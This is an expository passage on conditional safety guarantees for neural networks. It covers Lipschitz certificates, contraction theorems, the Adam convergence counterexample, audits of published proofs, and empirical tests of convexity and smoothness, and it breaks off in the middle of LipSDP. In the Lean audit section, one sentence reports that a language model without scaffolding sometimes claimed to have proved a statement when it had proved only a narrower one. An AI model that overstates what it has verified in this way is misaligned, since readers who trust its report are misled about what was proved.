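# Safety guarantees for neural networks and the conditions they depend on

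## What a conditional guarantee says

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using data. Nobody specifies its behaviour line by line, so anyone who wants to rely on a network has to test it or prove something about it. A proof can cover inputs that nobody will ever test. Mathematicians have proved that some networks give the same answer when an attacker tampers with the input, that some repeated computations settle on a stable result, and that some training procedures end at a good solution.

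Nearly all safety guarantees for neural networks have the form "if C, then the network is safe in sense S". The condition C is an assumption that the real system must satisfy for the conclusion to apply to it.

A classifier gives every possible label a score and predicts the label with the highest one. Let C be the requirement that moving the input by some distance never moves the list of scores by more than that distance. The conclusion S is that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the prediction, where the top score's lead over the second-highest determines that size. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks that satisfy C, compares two classifiers on one small photograph. One satisfies C by construction, and the theorem guarantees that its prediction will survive every change up to a distance of about 0.24. The other, an ordinary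 image network called ResNet-56, does not satisfy C. Its top score leads by 10.2, so applying the theorem anyway would give a safe distance of about 7.2, but the prediction flips at about 0.07, roughly a hundredth of that distance.

When C fails, the theorem does not imply that the network is robust or that it is fragile. The network may still behave well, but the proof is no evidence that it does. Brau and colleagues point out, for example, that a model trained on heavily altered images may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it.

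### Measures of sensitivity

The condition in the example carries the name of Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century German mathematician. A function f satisfies a Lipschitz condition with the number L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′,

where the double bars stand for length, here the ordinary Euclidean kind. The smallest L that works is the **Lipschitz constant** of f. Any proven upper limit on it is a **Lipschitz bound**, and may be far larger. The function 3x has constant 3. The function x² has none on the whole number line, because its slope grows without end.

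Published papers sometimes give an upper bound as the Lipschitz constant itself. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a review of the field, corrected an earlier paper that gave 1 as the constant of the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in networks. The true value is 1/4. This error doesn't invalidate a safety proof, because 1 is still a valid upper bound, though four times larger than necessary. But a proof that uses a number below the true constant fails, because that number is not an upper bound.

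Most layers of a network multiply their input by a matrix of weights. The **spectral norm** of a matrix W, written ‖W‖₂, is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and is the Lipschitz constant of the multiplication. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of successive layers gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the layers combined, but this bound is often loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each has spectral norm 2, so the bound is 4. But together they return every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

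Some networks apply the same step repeatedly, using each output as the next input. A **fixed point** of a map f is a state x that f leaves unchanged, so f(x) = x. A **contraction** is a map from a space to itself with a Lipschitz constant below 1, so applying it shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed factor. If the constant is at most 1, the map is nonexpansive.

The **spectral radius** of a matrix A, ρ(A), is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues (the factors by which A scales vectors that it keeps on the same line). It sets the long-run rate of growth or decay when A is applied repeatedly, while the spectral norm limits how much a single application can stretch a vector. The radius never exceeds the norm (Higham, 2024, *What Is the Spectral Radius of a Matrix?*), but it can be much smaller. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has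 spectral radius 0.5 and spectral norm just over 10. It sends the vector (0, 1) to (10, 0.5), stretching it about tenfold, but after twenty applications the vector's length is about 0.0004.

### The margin certificate

The theorem about the two image classifiers takes only a few lines to derive. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) states it in the form below.

Let F(x) be the vector of raw scores, or logits, and let m be the margin, the top score minus the runner-up. Suppose F has Lipschitz bound L, and let someone change the input by a vector δ. The scores then change by some vector Δ whose length is at most L‖δ‖. The gap between the winning label y and any rival j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. That difference is the inner product of Δ with a vector that has 1 in one place, −1 in another and zeros elsewhere. Such a vector has length √2, so the gap can shrink by at most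 √2 · L‖δ‖. To overtake, the rival must close a gap of at least m. No change smaller than

r = m / (√2 · L)

can therefore alter the prediction.

With a margin of 1.5, the radius is 1.5/1.414, or about 1.06, if L = 1, but only about 0.11 if L = 10. The margin alone therefore does not measure robustness, since a network can have a large margin simply because all its scores vary steeply. For ResNet-56, the margin of 10.2 vanishes within a distance of 0.07, which implies a Lipschitz constant of at least about 100.

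The radius r is a certificate, a proven statement about one input. It guarantees that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. A classifier that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified region. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that the formula for r is tight if only the Lipschitz property is known. In the worst case, the top score falls by m/2 while the runner-up rises by m/2, and some function with the same Lipschitz bound does this. Proving a larger radius therefore requires more information about the particular network.

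### Banach's fixed-point theorem

Most guarantees for repeated computations go back to a theorem in Stefan Banach's 1920 thesis. If f is a contraction with constant q on a complete space (one with no gaps where a limit should be), then f has exactly one fixed point, and applying f repeatedly converges to that point from any starting state.

Conrad's *The Contraction Mapping Theorem* gives the full proof, outlined here. Two fixed points at distance d from each other would have to satisfy d ≤ q · d, which is impossible for q below 1 unless d is zero, so there is at most one fixed point. One exists because each step of the iteration is at most q times as long as the step before. The lengths of the remaining steps therefore add up to no more than a geometric series, so the sequence converges, and because f is continuous, the limit is a fixed point.

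The same argument also bounds the speed of convergence. Each step multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most q, so after n steps the error is at most qⁿ times the original error. Cutting the error a thousandfold therefore takes at most ln 1000 / ln(1/q) steps, which is about 66 for q = 0.9, 690 for q = 0.99 and 6,900 for q = 0.999. If a paper proves only that q is below 1, convergence is guaranteed but may be too slow to matter.

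Conrad also shows that the remaining error is at most q/(1 − q) times the length of the last step, which gives a stopping rule. Without a value for q, the length of the last step doesn't show how close the state is to the fixed point. If the last step had length 0.001, the state is within 0.009 of the fixed point when q = 0.9, and within 0.099 when q = 0.99.

### When a condition fails

Both theorems state *sufficient* conditions, which guarantee the conclusion when they hold. If a check finds that they don't hold, the conclusion may still be true. A failed check would show the conclusion to be false only if the conditions were *necessary*, meaning that the conclusion can't be true without them.

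Two of Conrad's examples show that when a sufficient condition fails, the conclusion may still be true or may be false. The function e^(−x) is not a contraction on the number line, since it sends −2 and 0, which lie 2 apart, to points more than 6 apart. Repeating it still leads to the fixed point near 0.567 from any start, because two applications in a row form a contraction with a constant of about 0.37. The function x + 1/x, on the numbers from 1 upwards, narrowly fails the condition, since it brings any two points closer together but no single q below 1 works for every pair. It has no fixed point. Started at 1, the iteration reaches about 1,414 after a million steps and is by then moving only 0.0007 at a time, so an observer could easily think it had settled. NTNU's *Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and Applications*, course notes from a Norwegian university, gives even simpler cases. The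 maps x + 1 and x both have a constant of exactly 1, but x + 1 has no fixed point and x has infinitely many.

Higham records that the powers of a matrix A shrink to zero if and only if its spectral radius ρ(A) is below 1. A spectral norm below 1 is sufficient but not necessary, since the earlier matrix has norm 10 but radius 0.5, and its powers still shrink to zero. If a linear step has spectral radius 1.2, its powers do not shrink to zero, but if we know only that its norm is 1.2, they may or may not.

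Certificates are one-sided in the same way, so a small certified radius is weak evidence of fragility. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the sources of slack in the certificate for a network they had trained without special measures to control its Lipschitz constant. Their proven bound on the constant was about 40 times their estimate of its actual value. Using the constant near each input instead would have increased the radius by another factor of 1.13, and the smallest attack they found was a further 1.82 times as far out. Together, these factors put the nearest known attack at about 80 times the certified radius.

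The constant "near each input" is *local*, meaning that it holds only in some region, whereas a global constant holds for all inputs. Cosine is not a contraction on the whole number line, because its slope reaches 1, but between 0 and 1 the slope stays below 0.85. Cosine also maps that interval into itself, so an iteration that begins there stays there, and Banach's theorem applies. Readers of a local claim need to check that the region contains everything the conclusion covers. Suppose a classifier has margin 1.5 and satisfies L = 1 only within distance 0.5 of the input. The formula gives 1.06, but the guarantee holds only up to 0.5. This check is unavoidable for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention, the operation by which a transformer relates the words of a text to each other, has no finite Lipschitz constant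 over all inputs. Any finite constant for an unmodified transformer must therefore apply only to a restricted set of inputs.

If a system doesn't meet a theorem's conditions, an engineer can sometimes change the system until it does, but this doesn't help if the theorem is false. The standard example concerns Adam, the most popular algorithm for adjusting a network's weights during training. Kingma and Ba, who introduced it in 2015, gave a proof that on convex problems (bowl-shaped ones without misleading dips) its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, showed that the proof wrongly assumed that the change in the inverse of the step size never becomes negative. They also gave a counterexample on the interval from −1 to 1. The slope of the loss is a number C above 2 at every third step and −1 at the other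 two, so the best point is −1. Adam scales each step down according to the size of recent slopes, which shrinks the effect of the rare large slope until the two small ones outweigh it, and it ends at +1, the worst point. The example meets the theorem's stated conditions, so checking them would not have revealed the error.

Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, extended the failure to every fixed choice of Adam's two memory settings, with slopes no larger than 3. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) proved that Adam does converge if one fixes the problem first and then picks the settings to suit it. Meanwhile, Adam kept working in practice, even with settings that the original counterexample covered. Heilman and Mohanty list BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 among the language models whose developers used such settings.

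### The four statuses of a condition

Once a reader has found the condition, what matters is how well the paper supports it. Support comes in four grades.

| Status | What supports the condition | How to recognise it in a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced by design | The construction makes it true for every possible setting of the weights | A formula turns arbitrary parameters into admissible weights, with a proof that it always does |
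| Proved after training | A valid calculation on the finished weights | The paper reports a bound for the trained network and argues that the true value cannot exceed it |
| Measured at samples | Observations at particular inputs | The paper reports the largest value "observed" or "estimated" over a data set |
| Only assumed | Nothing beyond the statement | The condition follows the word "assume" and never reappears in the experiments |

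Measurement at samples is the grade of evidence most easily mistaken for proof. The steepest slope found over ten thousand images is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the slope at the next image may be steeper. For this reason, Tsuzuku and colleagues rule out using approximate local constants for certification.

Many papers also describe a network as "Lipschitz-constrained" when they have only added a term to the training objective that penalizes large weight matrices. Brau and colleagues distinguish this from enforcement, because the penalty competes with the main objective and moves the weights towards the permitted set without ensuring that they reach it. Any guarantee for such a network therefore depends on what was computed after training.

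Methods in the same paper can differ in whether they have a guarantee. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of limiting the spectral norm of a transformer's weight matrices. It proves that its "spectral soft cap" keeps the norm under the limit throughout training, provided that the weight updates come from the Muon optimizer, whose updates have a known size. Its "spectral hammer" has no such guarantee, as the paper acknowledges. The method resets only the largest stretch factor after each update, and several can grow in the same update.

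A proven guarantee can be too weak to be useful. To match the accuracy of an ordinary transformer with 145 million weights, Newhouse and colleagues had to let their proven Lipschitz bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to yield a certificate of any practical size. Yet on a batch of 393,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), the network's largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained baseline. This measurement covers only one batch, but it is better evidence of the network's stability than the bound is.

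## How often the conditions go unchecked

Measuring how often conditions go unchecked would require drawing a random sample of papers, listing the conditions of every theorem in them, and testing each condition on the network trained in that paper. Several groups have done parts of this work. Some audited proofs without examining any network, and others measured conditions on a few networks without counting how many papers rely on them. Most found conditions that were missing or did not hold. But their samples were small or not random, and they counted different things, so their results can't be combined into a single rate.

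Criticism of unchecked conditions predates the measurements of how common they are. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticized "spurious theorems", which authors insert to lend authority to experimental results even when the theorems don't support the paper's main claims. One of their examples is Steinhardt's own earlier work. Another is the paper that introduced Adam, which is mainly about non-convex problems such as training neural networks, although its convergence theorem covers only convex ones. Reddi and colleagues found an error in the theorem's proof, but even a correct proof would not make the theorem apply to neural network training.

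Lipton recalls an experienced colleague advising that a paper needed more equations, because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of depth. If that is right, authors have a reason to include a theorem whether or not its conditions fit. Lipton and Steinhardt thought the problem was everywhere, but they gave examples rather than counting cases, and they chose examples from established researchers' work to avoid singling out students.

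### Audits of published proofs

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 randomly chosen papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR. One run of the model listed possible mistakes, and a second run removed false alarms. The system flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, of which 54.0%, or about 2.5 per paper, were in mathematics and formulas. Most of the flagged mistakes were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might change a result or mislead a reader.

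To estimate precision, the share of flags that are real mistakes, the researchers checked 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. To estimate recall, the share of real mistakes that the system flags, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the system found 60%. Taken at face value, the two rates imply about 6.5 real mistakes per paper. But neither rate comes from typical papers, since all 60 papers in the precision test had at least one serious flag, and the recall test used planted errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

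The average for NeurIPS rose from 3.8 flags per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Some of the increase comes from longer files, because NeurIPS did not require appendices in the main file until 2024. When Bianchi and colleagues reran the check on the first ten pages of each paper, they still found an increase.

In one of their examples, a paper on networks that process graphs claimed that its network gives different graphs different outputs, provided that each component function is injective, meaning it never sends two different inputs to the same output. The proof relies on the step that two graphs with equal outputs have the same end nodes. But the last component pools the values at the end nodes without recording which node each value came from. Equal outputs therefore imply only that the collections of values are equal, so the stated condition is too weak for this step.

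An audit of this kind would miss most unmet conditions, because the model checks only the paper, not the trained network. A theorem that begins "assume that the network is a contraction" can follow correctly from its assumptions and pass the check even if no network in the experiments is a contraction. Many of the mathematical mistakes, such as typos in formulas, also have nothing to do with conditions. The rate at which conditions fail could therefore be higher or lower than 54.0%.

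A proof assistant allows a stricter check. It is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules from the stated hypotheses and earlier results. The next two projects use a proof assistant called Lean. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) presents a set of language model agents that translate a statistics paper's proofs into Lean, following the paper's own argument. Each result receives one of four verdicts: verified unconditionally, verified conditionally, issue recorded, or unfinished.

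Conditions can appear under two of these verdicts. "Verified conditionally" means that the proof works if certain further facts hold. The software lists each fact and records where it came from, including whether the paper cited it, asserted it without proof, or used it without stating it. One class of "issue recorded" is the assumption gap, in which a step needs a hypothesis that the paper does not state and that does not follow from what it does state.

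A demonstration that comes with the software contains the lemma that x² ≥ x for every real number x. Its proof relies on x and x − 1 always having the same sign, which is false when x lies between 0 and 1. The agents refuted the lemma with x = 1/2. Adding the condition that x lies outside that interval makes the lemma true.

She and Wang found the same kind of failure in a published paper on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples from a probability distribution. The paper presents a corollary as "a direct consequence" of a theorem, and one condition of the theorem limits how fast a gradient can grow. The corollary covers a family of cases indexed by a number β. The agents proved in Lean that the condition fails when β is between 2 and log₂ 6 (about 2.58) and holds for larger values. Seven years after the paper appeared, its authors posted a correction that describes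 the same range. Any reader could have checked the condition in that time, since it involves only a formula and no trained network.

In all, She and Wang ran the software on the uncorrected versions of three published papers, and it found the known error in each. They chose papers they knew contained errors, so the result is evidence that the method works, not an estimate of how common such errors are. They also gave the papers to the same language model with access to Lean but without the rest of their software. It sometimes reported a statement as proved when it had proved a narrower one. Narrowing a statement adds a condition, so a careless formal check can create the problem it is meant to detect.

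Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, come closer to giving a rate, though for pure mathematics. They wrote the main results of 50 papers in Lean, out of 207 that this leading journal published between 2020 and mid-2026. After reviewing the statements by hand, they had AI models audit them. In 7 of the 50 papers (14%), the audit found that a theorem is false as printed because an assumption is missing. Human reviewers had already caught a typing error in one other paper and, in another, an unstated requirement that certain sets be measurable.

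Nearly all the missing assumptions are trivial. One theorem about polynomials of degree n is false for n = 2 and needs n ≥ 3. Another gives an upper bound that contains the logarithm of a whole number ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is zero but the bounded quantity is positive, so the theorem needs ℓ ≥ 2. Specialists supply such conditions without noticing, and the authors Browning and colleagues consulted confirmed what they had meant. By 2 October 2026, other groups had submitted machine-checked proofs for 40 of the 50 corrected statements.

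The 14% figure does not carry over to machine learning. Browning and colleagues started with the statements that were easiest to write in Lean, and 36 of the 50 belong to the easiest of their five grades. They were also looking for conditions that papers had left out, whereas machine learning papers often state the condition but it is uncertain whether the network satisfies it. Someone who relies on formal proofs may find another of their results more useful. For 11 papers, the AI audit found mistakes in the team's own Lean statements, which had already passed expert review.

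A machine-checked proof shows that the conclusion follows from the stated hypotheses, but not that a trained system meets them. Lean could confirm the margin certificate, for example, but anyone who applied the certificate to ResNet-56 with L = 1 would still get a safe distance about a hundred times too large. To cover ResNet-56, the formal statement would have to include the network's weights, and the proof would have to derive a bound from them. Lean does provide a complete list of hypotheses, so the reader doesn't have to search the text for hidden ones.

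A formal check also does not show whether an assumption is so strong that the theorem proves little beyond it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, summarize a dispute over such an assumption in work on dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one. Dong and colleagues won an award at the 2022 ICML conference for a paper arguing that condensation can produce accurate models that also protect the privacy of the people in the data. Carlini and colleagues replied that, in statistical tests, the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline. They also objected that one assumption in the privacy proof was stronger than the result it was used to prove. If they are right, the proof could be valid and still give no reason to believe that the method is private, because anyone able to verify the assumption would already know more than the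 theorem proves.

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to open a track for refutations, and they present the dispute from the critics' side. They also explain that such problems can persist because the large machine learning conferences mostly leave corrections to the authors, whereas journals can attach a correction to a paper or force a retraction. In another of their cases, an OpenAI paper on learning to summarize gave an exact formula for how far a model's outputs shift when it generates several answers and keeps the best. Later work showed that the formula gives only a loose upper bound. By then, other researchers had used it to study what happens when a model is optimized too hard against an imperfect measure of quality. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no one who has checked whether those results change.

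### Convexity along real training runs

Many proofs that training reaches a good solution assume that the loss F, the error that training tries to reduce, is a convex function of the weights. A differentiable function is convex if it never falls below any of its tangents:

F(y) ≥ F(x) + ⟨∇F(x), y − x⟩ for all x and y,

where ∇F(x) is the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. Deep networks don't have convex losses, and theorists know it. But most of the proofs use only one consequence of convexity, and that consequence could still hold along the path that training takes. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, measured whether it does.

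Let x₁, …, x_T be the weights at successive steps of training, and let x* be the final weights of an earlier run. The **convexity ratio** is

K = Σ ⟨∇F(x_t), x_t − x*⟩ / Σ (F(x_t) − F(x*)).

The denominator of K is the total excess loss, which a convergence theorem has to bound. The numerator is the quantity the proof bounds, typically by a multiple of √T, where T is the number of steps. If F is convex, setting y = x* in the tangent inequality shows that K is at least 1, so the same bound applies to the total excess loss. Dividing by T shows that the average excess loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

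The argument still holds for some non-convex functions. If K lies between 0 and 1, the limit on the excess loss becomes 1/K times as large. For example, the function √(1 + |x|) − 1 is not convex, but its ratio with respect to the minimum at 0 always exceeds 1/2, so the limit at most doubles. The argument fails if the ratio is negative, which means that, on balance over the run, the downhill direction pointed away from x*.

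Tran and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on photographs from the small CIFAR-10 collection and the much larger ImageNet. They also trained the language models BERT and GPT-2. For each task, they used both SGDM, an optimizer that follows the gradient on small batches of data with some momentum from earlier steps, and AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer. Besides the ratio, they tested the tangent inequality between each set of weights and the one just before it.

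| Task | Tangent inequality between neighbouring steps, on average | Convexity ratio | Classical convergence argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Holds | Above 1 with AdamW, above 0.5 with SGDM | Applies, with a limit at most doubled |
| BERT | Holds in some stretches, fails in others | Between 0.1 and 1 | Applies, with a limit up to ten times as large |
| GPT-2 | Holds | Negative | Does not apply |
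| ImageNet | Fails | Similar lack of convexity to GPT-2 | Does not apply |

The two image tasks used the same architecture, but only one met the condition, so a check on one data set does not show whether the condition holds on another. GPT-2 passed the test between neighbouring steps but failed the one that the convergence theorem depends on. If a paper reported only the first test, the theorem would appear to apply to that run when it does not.

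All of these results are measurements at samples, using the loss on a large batch of data where the full loss took too much computation. They can refute convexity but not prove it, since a convex function must satisfy the inequality for every x*, and Tran and colleagues tried only one. A negative ratio also doesn't show whether the argument would work with a different end point.

Tran and colleagues write in their abstract that all the assumptions they tested "fail to reliably capture optimization performance". That is accurate if "reliably" means on every task, but it is harsher than their results. They explain that the classical argument still works on CIFAR-10 and BERT with a weaker limit.

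### Smoothness and the size of a step

For non-convex problems, theorists usually assume smoothness instead. A loss is smooth if its gradient has a finite Lipschitz constant L, so the slope can't change abruptly. At each step, gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the learning rate η from the weights. If η is below 2/L, the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero.

Taken literally, the condition fails for many networks. The common function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and no finite L can bound the change in gradient there. Researchers hope that training rarely reaches such points, so Tran and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed between consecutive steps, relative to the distance between them. The values stayed bounded in every experiment, but in many they reached between 10³ and 10⁶. If L is 10⁶, the theorem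 for plain gradient descent applies only to learning rates below 0.000002.

The measured L also depended on the learning rate, rising when the schedule lowered the rate late in training. Tran and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding by Cohen and colleagues about gradient descent on CIFAR-10, where the steepest curvature of the loss grew until it reached a level inversely proportional to the learning rate, then stayed near that level. So an engineer can't rely on L measured during one run to choose a safe learning rate for the next, since a smaller rate may lead training into a region where L is larger.

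Tran and colleagues last tested a step common to most smoothness proofs, which shows that each update moves downhill far enough to outweigh the error from curvature. They took the inner product of each update with a fresh gradient at the point where the update landed, and called it the update correlation. They argue that, if the usual proofs explain why training works, this number should be negative on average, because the loss should still be falling in the direction of the update. It was negative for simple convex problems but positive for deep networks in almost every experiment. The exception was GPT-2 on one text collection, where it also became positive when they shuffled the data.

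The update correlation can be positive even when the smoothness condition holds. For example, the loss x² has L = 2, and a gradient step with learning rate 0.95 goes from 1 to −0.9. The loss falls from 1 to 0.81, but at −0.9 it is rising in the direction of travel, and the update correlation is +3.42. The learning rate is below 2/L = 1, so the smoothness theorem covers this step and correctly predicts that the loss decreases. The positive values do show that real training overshoots, as Tran and colleagues also suggest when they compare the optimizer to something bouncing between the walls of a narrow ravine, so a proof that requires steps small enough to avoid overshooting does not describe these runs.

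A small change to the optimizer removes the need for the condition. Suppose that the optimizer proposes an update Δ and multiplies it by a random number s from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Integration by parts gives

E[F(x + sΔ) − F(x)] = E⟨∇F(x + sΔ), Δ⟩,

where E denotes the average over s. This is an exact equality, and it contains no smoothness constant. When Tran and colleagues trained GPT-2 in this way, the running total of the right-hand side closely followed the actual change in the loss. The equality shows how to measure progress, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be any, because the right-hand side still has to be negative.

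Other researchers have looked for conditions that fit training better. *No Wrong Turns* (2023) argues that current theoretical assumptions fail to describe typical deep-learning losses, and it measures other geometric quantities along the training path. These quantities followed stable patterns across a range of settings, and convergence theorems can use them in place of smoothness.

In *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, Shulgin (2026) keeps the smoothness condition but gives each layer its own limit on how fast the gradient can change. The limit is a constant plus a term that grows with the size of that layer's gradient, so it permits sharper curvature where the loss is steep. In training runs of NanoGPT, a small language model, this limit tracked the observed changes in the gradient better than a single constant did. The changes also differed widely from layer to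 layer, so a single constant for the whole network must be large enough for the layer where the gradient changes fastest, which makes it larger than the other layers need.

A more flexible condition is easier to fit, partly because it has more adjustable numbers. Shulgin fitted these numbers to the observed runs, so the condition was measured only at samples. Shulgin's thesis also shows that ignoring a mismatch between theory and practice can give the wrong answer. Some developers save memory by training random parts of a network separately, and Shulgin proves that one such method can settle away from the solution to the original problem, with an error that further training does not remove.

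### A contraction condition that training only encourages

Contraction conditions appear in proofs about many repeated computations, including looped transformers, which apply the same block of weights many times, and plug-and-play methods, which reconstruct images by applying a learned denoiser repeatedly. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a single theorem can mix conditions of different status, though one paper is no evidence of how often such conditions hold. The paper is about model collapse, which happens when developers train each version of a generative model on the output of the previous one. Errors accumulate, and the output becomes worse and less varied.

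Han and colleagues add a second network, a filter that selects which synthetic examples to keep. Let e be the error in the model's parameters. One round of training turns e into A(e)e plus random noise, where A(e) is a matrix that describes the filter's effect. Their theorem, which has three main conditions, states that the probability of an error above any given size goes to zero.

| Condition | What the paper offers in support | Status |
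|---|---|---|
| The filter shrinks every possible error | A penalty during training when the filter fails to shrink the current error | Measured at samples, at best |
| The pull is strong enough at each distance from zero | A formula for the required pull that satisfies this | Enforced by design, if the filter delivers that pull |
| The noise shrinks to zero over the rounds | A remark that it does so when the number of samples grows | Only assumed |

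The first condition applies to all errors, but the penalty acts only on those that come up in training. The paper says readers "need not to worry" about whether the filter satisfies the condition, because the penalty will lead it there, yet its convergence analysis shows only that gradient descent "may converge" to such a filter. Brau and colleagues' distinction between a penalty and enforcement applies here. A further gap is that the penalty measures errors against an estimate from examples labelled as good, because nobody knows the true parameters in a real application.

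Han and colleagues also use "contraction" in a weaker sense than Banach's theorem does. In their example formula, the required percentage reduction in error gets smaller as the error approaches zero. If V is the suitably weighted squared error, a round has to reduce V by 29% when V is 1 but by only 0.5% when V is 0.01. No single factor below 1 covers every case, as with the function x + 1/x. The second condition still brings the error to zero, but more slowly. Under their theorem on speed, the bound for this formula shrinks no faster than 1/t after t rounds, whereas a contraction in Banach's sense would give exponential decay.

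The third condition causes the most trouble. The abstract states that errors vanish even if the number of samples stays constant. But with an ordinary estimator and a constant number of samples, each round adds about as much noise as the last, so the noise does not shrink to zero and the theorem does not apply. Suppose the filter halves the error in every round and the noise has a fixed variance v. The variance of the error then settles at 4v/3. The filter still helps, because without it the variance would grow by v in every round, but a bounded error is a weaker guarantee than the vanishing error the abstract describes. To make the error vanish, the developer has to increase the number of samples over time, though any rate of growth is enough.

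Predictions of collapse also depend on a condition, that each new model trains without real data. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that researchers in several influential papers trained each new model only on the previous model's output, which they compare to throwing away the internet. When other researchers mixed real and synthetic data, they found little or no degradation. Han and colleagues' procedure also trains each generation after the first on synthetic examples alone, so a developer who keeps the real data may not face the danger their filter addresses.

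## Measuring the Lipschitz constant of a trained network

Suppose a theorem requires a trained network to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. Anyone with the weights can try to check this by computing bounds on the constant. An upper bound of 8 would prove that the network meets the requirement, and a lower bound of 12 would prove that it doesn't. If the best upper bound is 500 and the best lower bound is 3, we can't tell whether the network meets the requirement.

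The upper and lower bounds can be far apart even for a very small network. Putting a ReLU between the earlier pair of layers that undo each other, W₁ = diag(2, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(0.5, 2), gives a network that only replaces negative inputs with zero. Its Lipschitz constant is still 1, and the product of the spectral norms still gives an upper bound of 4. Sampling the gradient at a point where both inputs are negative gives a lower bound of 0, because small changes there don't affect the output. From these two bounds, we know only that the constant is between 0 and 4.

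### What NP-hardness rules out

A ReLU network is linear on any region of inputs where the same neurons are active. With one hidden layer, its matrix of slopes in such a region is W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of this matrix over all the activation patterns that occur. The two neurons in the example give four patterns, few enough to check by hand, but 100 neurons can give up to about 10³⁰.

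Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that deciding whether a network's Lipschitz constant is below a given number is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with two layers of weights. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every such network. Their proof starts from a problem known to be NP-hard, maximizing a convex quadratic function over a cube, and builds a network whose Lipschitz constant gives the answer.

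This result concerns the worst case over all networks. It doesn't rule out finding the exact constant of a particular network, or fast methods that give a valid but loose upper bound.

A fast method with a guaranteed limit on its error would be more useful, but even a loose guarantee may be impossible. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) proved that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. Their result holds whether distance is measured by the largest change to any coordinate or by the sum of the changes. The hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP is probably enough, because Jordan and Dimakis derived their result from the difficulty of finding large independent sets in graphs, and Zuckerman proved in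 2007 that even approximating those is NP-hard.

### Multiplying the layers

The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it doesn't change the product. The bound can be computed even for very large networks, but it equals the true constant only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. In the two-layer example, these directions are perpendicular.

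Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound on the network's constant, but the overestimate compounds with depth. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks on inputs with two coordinates, where a fine grid search finds nearly the true constant. With four layers, the product was 33 and the grid search found 6.6. With ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the grid search found 17.1, so the bound was over a thousand times too large. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product was about 36 million. With a margin of 10, that bound would certify a radius of 0.0000002.

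Even this bound can be invalid if a spectral norm is underestimated. Programs usually compute the norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. The result is how much the matrix stretches that vector, which can't exceed the norm but may fall short of it. If the program stops too early, the supposed upper bound may be too small, so careful researchers report how they controlled this error.

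### Semidefinite programming

A tighter method has to account for what happens between the layers. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced one called LipSDP, which uses the fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. If two inputs to the network differ by Δx, the input to neuron i changes by some amount aᵢ and its output changes by bᵢ. The bound on the slope means that bᵢ lies between 0 and aᵢ, so bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) is never negative.

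LipSDP gives each neuron a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest ρ such that

‖Δf‖² + 2 Σ λᵢ bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≤ ρ ‖Δx‖²

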